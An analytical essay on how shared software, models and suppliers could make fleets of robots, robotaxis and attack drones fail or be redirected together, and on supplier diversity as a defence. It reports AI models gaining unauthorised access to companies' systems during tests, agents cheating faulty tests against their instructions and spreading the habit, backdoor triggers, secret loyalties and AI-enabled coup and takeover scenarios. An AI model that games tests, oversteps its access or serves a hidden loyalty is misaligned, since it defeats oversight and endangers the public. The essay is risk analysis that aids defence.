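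Current programmes tend to use the same software in many different airframes. The Shrike order is one example. Another is Nemyx, software Auterion announced in September 2025 that makes drones from several manufacturers act as one swarm. DroneLife reports that any drone with Auterion's operating system can get Nemyx through a software upgrade. Ukraine has begun to approve and buy autonomy modules separately from the drones that carry them, which makes it easier for many manufacturers to choose the same module.

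This trend still involves only a small share of drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* reports that a Pentagon contract was to supply 33,000 Auterion modules by the end of 2025. Ukraine made more than 4 million drones that year and aims for more than 7 million in 2026, according to the *Unmanned Tech Brief* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The 33,000 modules are less than 1% of the 2025 total, and the 50,000 Shrikes are less than 1% of the 2026 target. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted in autumn 2025 that most frontline drones would have similar guidance within six to nine months, but he sells the product. Even if he was right, several suppliers would probably have shared the market.

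### Faults that wait in storage

An FPV attack drone usually flies once and may spend months in a crate first, whereas a robotaxi drives for years and reports to its operator every day. The drone's software changes only when someone plugs it in, so a large stock of drones often contains several versions. A bad update would therefore spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's did, and crews might use up many of the affected drones before anything triggered the fault.

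A large order can leave tens of thousands of stored drones with the same software version. Suppose an army receives 50,000 identical drones in September and uses 500 a day. The software has a fault that appears only below freezing, and the first hard frost comes after 40 days. By then the army has used 20,000 drones without trouble, and the remaining 30,000 all have the fault. Unlike a carmaker, which could send a repair over the air, the army has to get the drones to workshops. This may be fairly quick if there are enough workshops. If 400 workshops each repaired 20 drones a day, the work would take four days, plus transport.

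Dormant faults are harder to diagnose in drones than in cars. A faulty car and its records usually survive, as they did when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes. An attack drone destroys its own computer or crashes behind enemy lines, so the only evidence may be the pilot's video. Rare faults can also appear one at a time in a car fleet as it covers millions of miles in ordinary use, but not in drones that sit in storage.

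An offline drone cannot receive a trigger sent by a server, but something already in the drone or in view of its camera could still trigger a fault. Some GPS receivers failed in April 2019, when the system's week counter returned to zero, as it does about every 20 years. A fault in how a drone handles dates could likewise appear in every crate at once. Express updates just before launch would help repair such faults, but they would also leave less time to discover a new fault before many crews used the update.

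A planted trigger may be more practical against attack drones than against warehouse robots, because attack drones fly to the enemy's vehicles. If someone had secretly trained a shared targeting model to ignore vehicles with a certain painted mark, the enemy would only have to paint that mark on its trucks. The model would work normally in every test without the mark, and the misses would look like bad luck. Nobody has reported such an attack. It would require access to the model or its training data, but it would work even if the drones had no network connection.

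## Whether one component could turn a fleet against people

No one has yet used a shared component to turn a fleet of vehicles or robots against people. The argument that someone could do so has five premises:

1. Enough machines exist that can do serious harm.
2. They depend on a common component.
3. A hostile person or AI system controls that component, or can change it.
4. Whoever controls it can redirect the machines, not just stop them.
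5. People can't regain control before the harm is done.

All five premises have to be true of the same machines at the same time. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But they aren't independent, because an AI system that could break into a well-guarded update server would probably also be good at writing software to steer the machines and keeping their owners locked out. If there were an even chance that such a system existed, and it made the last three premises true together, the overall chance would be 12.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument depends so heavily on how capable AI becomes.

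### Three accounts of the danger

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that one software update might be enough to make millions of robots serve an adversary. They imagine a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A hostile state with AGI, or a misaligned AGI acting for itself, might find a flaw that many robots share and use it to give them new instructions. In the most detailed example, robots, vehicles and drones jointly attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, disrupting a third of America's container shipping capacity.

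The same researchers expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practice, properly applied, could mitigate most of the risks. Their main exception is robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who want to seize power, including those who already have a lot of it. A coup has always needed soldiers willing to take part, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been an important check. Robots that replaced soldiers could remove it. The paper describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

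- A leader gives the order, and the robots obey because their designers put that leader's commands above the law.
- The robots have a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that built their AI.
- Someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some of the army's machines and disables others.
- Someone uses AI to design and build a private force quickly and in secret.

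A private force would not depend on anyone else's fleet. The other routes all work through something that many machines share, whether a rule about whom to obey, a trained model or a security flaw. The rule could go wrong even if nobody planned it. Forethought gives the example of robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first.

The oldest and most general account is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano supposes that companies, police forces and armies hand over more and more work to AI systems, and that some of these systems come to seek influence. Training might not remove them, because doing good work is also a good way to gain influence. They would behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour.

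Christiano argues that society might eventually be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", and that the systems would then have less reason to behave as intended. The failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, and other systems would start to fail too as they faced conditions their training had not covered.

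The failures Christiano describes are correlated in a slightly different sense. The systems fail together because they face similar incentives and because each failure makes the next more likely, so they don't need to share a program, a key or a supplier. If this is right, buying each fleet from a different company would not entirely remove the danger.

The essay is hard to test, though. A later commenter complained that it does not make clear whether AI would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure for the failure to be irrecoverable. Christiano had said that any precise vision of the catastrophe would be very unlikely to come true. That is reasonable, but it gives governments little idea of what to watch for.

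### Enough capable machines

Vermeer and colleagues compare the number of mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones worldwide with the number of people who would have to deal with them. They find that the machines far outnumber the US government's entire civilian and military workforce. One of the forecasts they use is that shipments of mobile robots will reach 2.8 million by 2030.

This count is a poor measure of how much harm the machines could do, because a small camera drone and a robotaxi each count as one robot. Vermeer and colleagues themselves note that a hacked Roomba vacuum is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid. They also compare a worldwide total with one country's workforce, so the gap within the United States would be smaller.

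An attacker may not need millions of machines. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought notes that some coups have needed only a few battalions, as long as these could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few battalions might total 2,000 people. By comparison, Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covered 3,871 cars.

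Today's robots lack the abilities needed for a coup. Robotaxis can block roads, but they can't occupy a ministry or arrest a president. Forethought said in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup, and this still seems to be true. Even in Ukraine, the large orders for AI guidance cover only a small share of the drones, and a module that steers a drone over the last 500 metres is far less capable than a robot soldier would be.

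Less ambitious attacks need much less capable machines. Vermeer and colleagues mention hijacked cars that cause collisions, and existing robotaxis are capable enough for that. The premise therefore probably already holds for an attack on one city, though probably not for seizing a country.

### A component they all depend on

Much of the evidence for this premise comes from ordinary engineering. All of Waymo's recalled cars had the same defect, and competing drone makers buy the same autonomy kits.

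Forethought gives a reason why an army's machines might come to have even more in common. If one AI project pulled well ahead of the rest, its systems might design most new military equipment. Under time pressure, they might reuse the same techniques and software in most of their designs. A few flaws could then compromise most of an army's autonomous machines, including those that look unrelated and come from different factories.

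This prediction depends on one project gaining a large lead. Sharing between fleets is also limited at present. When Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, its competitors' cars kept running. An attacker who wanted cars, drones and humanoids to act together, as in RAND's ports example, would need either a flaw common to all of them or a separate way into each fleet.

AI might make the separate intrusions practical. Suppose a city has 20 fleets, and a skilled team needs six months to break into one. A single team would need ten years to break into all 20, and by then the owners would have replaced much of the software. An AI system that could do the team's work, running as 20 copies, would need six months. The danger would then come mostly from how much work the attacker could do, and using different suppliers would help less than it does against a human team. Forethought still recommends that governments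 buy military AI from several providers, mainly to guard against secret loyalties.

### Who controls the component

People have already broken into servers that control or update machines, as in the attacks on Viasat and Quantum Systems. In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.

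Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a test, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in a test in May, according to a report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

None of these incidents involved a fleet of robots, vehicles or drones. The malicious package comes closest to an attack on an update channel, because many developers' computers download from the same public repository. But 15 systems is a small number, and a carmaker's update server should be better protected than a repository where anyone can publish.

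The incidents are better evidence of ability than of hostile aims. Anthropic found that each model was working alone on its assigned task, and that none tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. The models ran without the safeguards that the company puts on its public versions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. However, a human attacker could supply a hostile aim by telling a model without safeguards which company to attack.

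Existing security practice is the best objection to this premise. If a carmaker divides its signing keys as Uptane recommends, an intruder who breaks into one server can withhold updates but can't send malware to the whole fleet. Vermeer and colleagues are right that such measures would help a lot, but companies have to adopt them, and Unitree's update packages and DJI's cloud service both lacked fairly basic protection. The robots most in need of good security may come from young companies in a hurry to sell them.

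A government could gain control of a fleet without breaking in by putting pressure on a robot maker in its own country, since the maker already has access to its robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry about this with China, where many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are based. Countries that buy their robots from America could have a similar worry about the American government.

A secret loyalty would be harder to see than pressure on a supplier. In a scenario Forethought describes, the head of an AI company replaces many of the staff with AI systems that follow orders, and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on. Some years later, an army buys robots designed by one of these models. The army may test them thoroughly, but by then the loyalty has passed through several generations of models, and AI systems inside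 the company may have worked hard to make sure the robots pass the tests.

Experiments give some support to part of this story. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", language models that hide a behaviour until a chosen trigger appears, and the BadVLA and GoBA experiments did much the same with models for robot arms. But a trigger that makes an arm pick up the wrong box is far simpler than a lasting loyalty to one person. Forethought itself said in 2025 that trained deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because the work would involve too many people.

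Forethought expects that obstacle to weaken as AI takes over AI development, since fewer people would then see how a company trains its models. Detection methods should also improve. Which side gains more may depend on whether outside auditors can examine the training data and the model's internal workings, and whether their AI tools are as good as the company's.

### Redirecting the machines

Redirecting machines takes far more skill than stopping them, and using them against people takes even more. The attacker's software has to find its targets and handle unexpected obstructions. Many vehicles also have separate systems that brake for obstacles, which the attacker would have to defeat.

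In the GoBA experiments, the robot model OpenVLA completed the attacker's task 58.4% of the time, and π0 97.0%. If an attack needed five such actions in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, OpenVLA would complete about 7% of attacks and π0 about 86%. Robots' clumsiness therefore offers some protection today, but improvements that make robots more useful to their owners also reduce that protection.

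Future attackers might not need to write any control software. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that someone could send malicious instructions to a robot's AI instead of malicious code. If a warehouse robot accepts instructions such as "take this crate to gate 4", an intruder with access to it could send the crate to a different gate. The robot's maker has already done the harder work of making it walk, see and grip.

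The robot's AI may refuse a plainly harmful instruction, since developers train many models to do so. The intruder would then have to get around that training, replace the model or disguise the task. Disguise is probably the hardest of these to prevent. A robot that carries a crate to the wrong gate cannot tell what is in it, and each robot in a large operation might receive only a small, innocent-looking part of the task.

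Vermeer and colleagues argue that a robot that can't run a large AI model is less useful to an attacker with AGI. Limiting the computing power inside robots would help against an attacker who wants them to keep operating after they lose their connection. It would help less if the robots normally take their plans from a model in the cloud, because an attacker who controlled the server could do the planning there.

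An attacker also doesn't have to redirect every machine. In Forethought's hacking scenario, the attacker disables some of the army's machines and takes control of others. If the attacker could redirect only 500 of an army's 10,000 robots but could disable the rest, the 500 would face no opposition from other robots. The difficulty of redirecting machines would then be less of an obstacle than it seems, although the 500 would still face any human soldiers the army had kept.

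### Regaining control in time

RAND has used a game to explore how the American government might respond to such an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. A total of 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

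In the game's first turn, a cyberattack hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

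What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Necessary partner |

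A government can't easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the best response in the second. The players wanted a faster way to trace AI attacks, but tracing may be slow when robots are involved, because an honest error, a backdoor and a misaligned model can look the same on video.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and neutralising dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But the players had no plan for carrying them out. In all four runs they wanted to shut down the machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could. They did not know which machines were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

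To prepare one, the government would need to know which machines are in use and get the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, many of which are abroad. It would also need a way to switch off a machine whose software no longer responds to its owner's commands. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights, with good reason. If officials could operate the switches remotely, the system controlling them would be a new common component, and an intruder who took it over could stop every machine in the country.

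The game tests responses and does not estimate how likely such an attack is. RAND's designers wrote the AI's success into the scenario, focused on loss of control, and acknowledged that it is unclear how control would be lost. The players had two hours, no preparation and no staff, so a real government might do better. The missing shutdown plan is stronger evidence, because several players had held senior posts and would probably have known if one existed.

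Robots depend on people for power and repairs, which gives people an important advantage that the game gave little weight to. Suppose an attacker takes over 5,000 robots whose batteries last four hours. If the owners cut the electricity to every charging station an hour later, all the robots would stop within five hours of the takeover. To keep them running, the attacker would also have to capture the charging stations and the power supply. Over weeks, the attacker would also need spare parts and somebody to fit them.

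This limits how long an attack can last more than how much damage it does at the start. An attack like the one on the ports could be over in a few hours. Waymo took more than four hours to pause its service in San Francisco, even with full control of its own cars. People's dependence on robots could also make recovery harder. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots have taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people may be left to fix the damage after an attack.

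Christiano argues that the advantage disappears as people delegate more. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he imagined a world that had handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People who wanted to undo this would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. If robots ran the power stations and the repair shops, people could no longer easily cut off the robots' electricity. The world is still very far from this, since people do nearly all of this work today.

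### Whether an AI would choose robots

Even if all five premises were true, an AI system seeking power might not use a fleet to get it. The researcher Carl Shulman commented that Christiano's essay could mislead readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies, when by that stage any effective army would be robotic. Christiano replied that there are easier ways for things to go wrong than for machines to win a clean war.

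The essay describes some ways influence-seeking systems might gain power, including legal means, manipulation and deception. Military leaders might give an order and find that nothing happens. An AI that could get what it wanted by running companies and advising governments would have little reason to risk an open attack, which might unite people against it while they could still win.

Christiano and Shulman don't necessarily contradict each other. An AI might gain power mostly without robots and then rely heavily on them to keep it, because people could not take control back from systems that also commanded the army. The easier routes to power are therefore a reason to doubt a sudden robot uprising, but they give little reason to think AI in general is safe.

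The objection is also weaker when the attacker is human. Terrorists may want visible violence for its own sake. People who stage a coup have to hold buildings and detain opponents, which is hard to do with persuasion alone. A fleet that obeys orders might be their easiest way to do both.

Another objection in the comments is that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might try to prevent one. A reply compared them with the leaders of rich democracies, who don't launch coups together because most of them can't see what they would gain. AI systems with enough influence might see it differently if a catastrophe looked like a faster or surer way to gain more influence than working within the rules.

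The discussion then turned to whether enough systems could coordinate while others opposed them. One commenter thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company today, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Shared software makes it easier, since a fleet that runs on a single model might not need to coordinate. Fleets that run on other models would be most likely to resist.

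## Diversity of suppliers and software

If a fleet's machines come from several suppliers, a bad update or a stolen key at one supplier should leave the others' machines working. How much this helps depends on how many machines an attacker needs and how much the suppliers still have in common. Experiments suggest that separately written programs, and AI models from different companies, have more in common than a buyer would expect.

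### One supplier or five

Suppose one supplier provides the software for every robot in a country, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker compromises the supplier and gains control of all the robots. If the robots were divided equally among five suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the average share of robots lost would still be 1% a year. Losing some robots in a given year would be more likely, but losing all of them would be much less likely.

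If five suppliers each have an independent 1% chance of falling in a given year, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Large losses are very rare. There are ten ways to pick three suppliers out of five, and each trio has a 0.01^3 chance of falling in the same year, so the chance that three or more fall is about 1 in 100,000.

Using five suppliers is an excellent trade-off if an attacker needs more than half of the robots, but a bad one if a fifth is enough. A fifth could be enough. The 800 or so Waymo cars caught in the San Francisco power cut held up an ambulance and fire crews, and a city with 4,000 robotaxis split evenly among five companies would have 800 from each. An army with 10,000 robots split the same way would have 2,000 from each supplier, and some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, which is about the same number of soldiers.

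Many more suppliers would help. With 20 equal suppliers, an attacker who needs a fifth of the robots has to compromise four suppliers in the same year, which has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of happening. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised would be 18%. But few markets have 20 suppliers. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organisation used ten operating systems that shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10% of its computers at risk, but dismissed the idea because finding more than three would be nearly impossible. Buyers have far more choice than that in drone airframes, but not in the autonomy kits inside them.

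The calculation's most important assumption is that suppliers are compromised independently of one another. It also assumes that they have equal shares and equal risks, and that whoever compromises a supplier gets all of its machines. Two compromises in the same year count as simultaneous, which makes the figures too pessimistic, because the compromises might be months apart and give owners time to respond. But the calculation is too optimistic in treating attacks as random. A determined attacker would try all five suppliers, and could stay hidden inside one until it had compromised others.

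### When suppliers share a cause of failure

Reliability engineers use a number called the beta factor (β) for the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each supplier's 1% risk comes from something all five share, such as a chip or a cloud service, and the rest is its own. The yearly chance of losing all five is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)^5 = 0.001 + 0.00000000006

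or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the shared tenth, as in the earlier example of 10,000 robots.

| Suppliers the attacker needs | Chance with one supplier for the whole fleet | Chance with five independent suppliers | Chance with five suppliers and β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 1% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Any two | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Any three | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
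| All five | 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

Adding suppliers hardly changes the chance of losing the whole fleet (bottom row). With β at 0.1, that chance is about 1 in 1,000 whether there are five suppliers or fifty. Reducing β to 0.01 would cut it to 1 in 10,000. An operator that already has a few suppliers and worries about losing the whole fleet should therefore look for what those suppliers share before adding another.

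This model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every supplier fail, whereas a real flaw might affect only two of the five. β is also very hard to estimate from experience. Three of five independent suppliers would fail in the same year about once in 100,000 years, compared with about once in 1,000 years if β were 0.1, so 20 years of records would probably look the same either way. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that where failures have to be extremely rare, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Researchers can still run programs through a million difficult cases and see whether several fail on the same ones.

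### Programs written separately

The best-known experiment of this kind tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a machine runs all the versions and uses the majority result. The method works well only if the versions rarely produce the same error.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment on 27 versions of a program written by students at two American universities. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an extra version they had checked thoroughly.

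Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The results in Knight and Leveson's tables can also be roughly compared with the beta factor. The programs failed 18,962 times, and about a fifth of those failures happened on an input that also made another program fail. If the programs had failed independently, the share would have been about 1%. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so the correlation was far from complete, and a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Voting doesn't protect fleets from different suppliers, though, because each machine runs only its own supplier's software.

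The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when the angles are nearly equal and the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics, not the specification. People working separately will get the same parts of a problem wrong because some parts are harder than others.

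The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most were written by people with little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers later accused some of them of inaccuracy. But a new version of the experiment supports their findings. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test and were then run on a million inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) summarises the results.

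| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs failed less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as expected by chance, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The totals for the three languages are almost the same, so the same few hundred inputs may have caused failures in all of them. If so, a supplier gains little independence by rewriting its software in another language.

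As suppliers let AI write more of their code, two robot makers with separate offices and staff may both be using the same coding agent. A buyer who compares their code may find it looks completely different, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) treats this as a separate question from whether the programs fail on the same inputs. A buyer would do better to test both suppliers' software in the same difficult situations and count the shared failures.

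### AI models from different companies

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models make errors independently. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 13%.

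The comparison with random guessing somewhat overstates how similar the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two models from the same company agreed more often than two from different companies, but on Helm the difference was only 2.2 percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, and the best models made the most similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. Buying the two best models may therefore provide less independence than buying a good model and a mediocre one.

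Suppliers may also share more than they disclose. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. A buyer who signed contracts with both companies could have received what was in practice one model.

In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms rank job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all 20 would have been 0.75^20, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Some of them were probably weaker candidates, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference. But a calculation that assumes independence can still be a poor predictor of what 20 separate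 AI systems will do.

Nobody seems to have run the same test on the models that control robots. Their errors might be more correlated than those of language models, because many developers train on the same public demonstrations. They might also be less correlated, because different developers' robots have different cameras and arms.

AI models from different companies can also share a training method. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They point out that ten safeguards are no better than one if they always fail together.

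Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques and found that three that developers can adopt cheaply are much alike: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, if its abilities grew too far or too suddenly, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. They found that only one of the seven, a proposal for AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, does not depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations.

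They reached these judgements by reasoning, not experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. If the judgements are roughly right, a misaligned model at one supplier would be a reason to suspect the other suppliers' models. If three developers all trained their models on ratings, robots running those models might pass the same tests and misbehave under the same conditions.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

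Different suppliers' models can also become more alike once they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault, submit honest code and fail, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code just to pass the test.

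In one experiment, teams of agents kept a shared record of their work. When an agent saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway, probably because the rejected code still showed them a method that worked.

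Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents in the network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating on the first problem reached 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

Robots from different makers could also fail in the same way if they read a common log. Suppose the AI planner in one warehouse robot marks a shelf as checked without looking, and the warehouse software accepts this. Planners from other makers might read the entry and start doing the same, even if none of them would have done it alone. This is only a possibility, since every task in Vaid's experiments was a programming problem. An operator could reduce the risk by giving each robot only the log information it needs,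 and by removing rejected work instead of just labelling it.

One result supports using several suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested did copy. But in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a buyer can't assume that one developer's models will always be more honest. All the agents in the large networks ran the same OpenAI model, so those runs can't show whether a few dozen agents from another developer would have slowed the spread.

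### The argument over monocultures

Computer security experts were debating software diversity long before robots had AI models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, in which computers were so alike that one attack could spread through nearly all of them. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues argued that spare computers protect well against random faults but are no help against an attack that can reach every copy, so a country also needs different kinds of computers.

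One proposal was that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry, on the view that this would remove the risk. That limit is sensible if the danger is that everything stops, because at least half of the computers would keep working, but it is far too high for a fleet that an attacker might take over. Half of an army's robots would be more than most attackers need, so a limit for armed robots should depend on how many it would take to do serious harm.

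By 2003, a skilled attacker could already use several flaws in one attack. Geer and colleagues describe Nimda, a self-spreading program that could get into a computer through any of five flaws. An attacker could similarly target a mixed fleet with a single attack that exploits one flaw in each supplier's software. This takes more work than attacking one supplier, but AI tools that find flaws quickly reduce that work.

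Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argued that the report, which he had co-written, underestimated the cost of diversity. In his view, an organisation with two operating systems needs experts in both, and a single system that experts have locked down is far more secure than two that their administrators understand less well. Two systems also provide little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato that protect South American farmers from blight, and an intruder who only needs a way in can choose the weaker system. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had already objected that a company with a mix of computers has to track the flaws in all of them.

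Schneier also pointed out that ordinary computers are less alike than they seem. The Storm worm infected only between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, partly because the others had different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs. A robot fleet has much less of this accidental variety because one company manages all its settings. FCA US estimated that all the Jeeps in its recall had the defect.

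Diversity also leaves each version less tested. In a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month on the same software, a fault that shows up about once in 10 million miles will appear after about a month. If five suppliers share the driving equally, each version covers only 2 million miles a month, and a fault that rare in one of them will take about five months to appear. Fewer cars will have it, but the other four versions will have rare faults of their own.

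If each of the five suppliers also has less money for security, its yearly risk might rise from 1% to 2%. The average loss would then double, and the chance of losing at least one supplier would be 9.6%. The chance of losing three or more would be about 1 in 13,000, assuming independence, which is still far lower than the 1 in 100 risk with a single supplier. Even fairly careless suppliers could therefore be worth having if only a very large loss would be a disaster. If every loss is serious, one well-defended supplier may be better.

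The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the advice of a workshop of experts, which was to go ahead but add other protections. The workshop divided attacks into three kinds, and each has a parallel among the attacks on fleets:

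- Configuration attacks use a mistake in how someone set up a system, like the misconfigured device that let intruders into Viasat's network. A single setup that experts have checked is the best protection, and diversity makes mistakes more likely.
- Technology attacks use a flaw in the software itself, like the one in Unitree's update packages. A monoculture makes these much worse.
- Trust attacks take advantage of one system's willingness to believe another, as DJI's servers believed any genuine token. Diversity may make these worse too, because an intruder needs only one weak machine that the others trust.

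For technology attacks, the workshop recommended artificial diversity, in which each computer arranges the same program differently in its memory, so attacks that rely on finding something at a particular address usually fail. This costs far less than a second supplier, and Windows Vista already did it for the operating system. However, a failed attack often crashes the program, so an attempt to redirect a fleet may stop its machines instead. Stopping is better than being redirected for a parked delivery robot, but worse for a drone in flight. Artificial diversity also doesn't prevent a malicious update with a valid signature from running correctly on every machine.

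### Military AI from several developers

Forethought recommends that armies develop military AI with several independent AI projects, and that no maker supply enough of an army's autonomous weapons to stage a coup with them. It adds that the makers must also rely on different AI projects. Buying drones from five makers gives little protection if all five use one AI company's models to design or fly them, because a secret loyalty in those models could end up in every drone.

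Using several suppliers should protect better against secret loyalties than against ordinary errors. Two companies' models may share errors because they learned from similar data, but a secret loyalty is to a particular person, and rival companies are unlikely to choose the same one. Anyone who wanted to control both companies' robots would need accomplices in each. If two companies had separately planted loyalties to their own leaders, their robots might well get in each other's way.

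Forethought suggests that several projects of similar ability could also monitor one another's systems. However, Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade others overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A model from a second developer could likewise overlook an unintended mistake in a robot's plan. It would be more likely to notice a loyalty deliberately planted in the first model, which it would be unlikely to share unless someone had trained it on that model's output.

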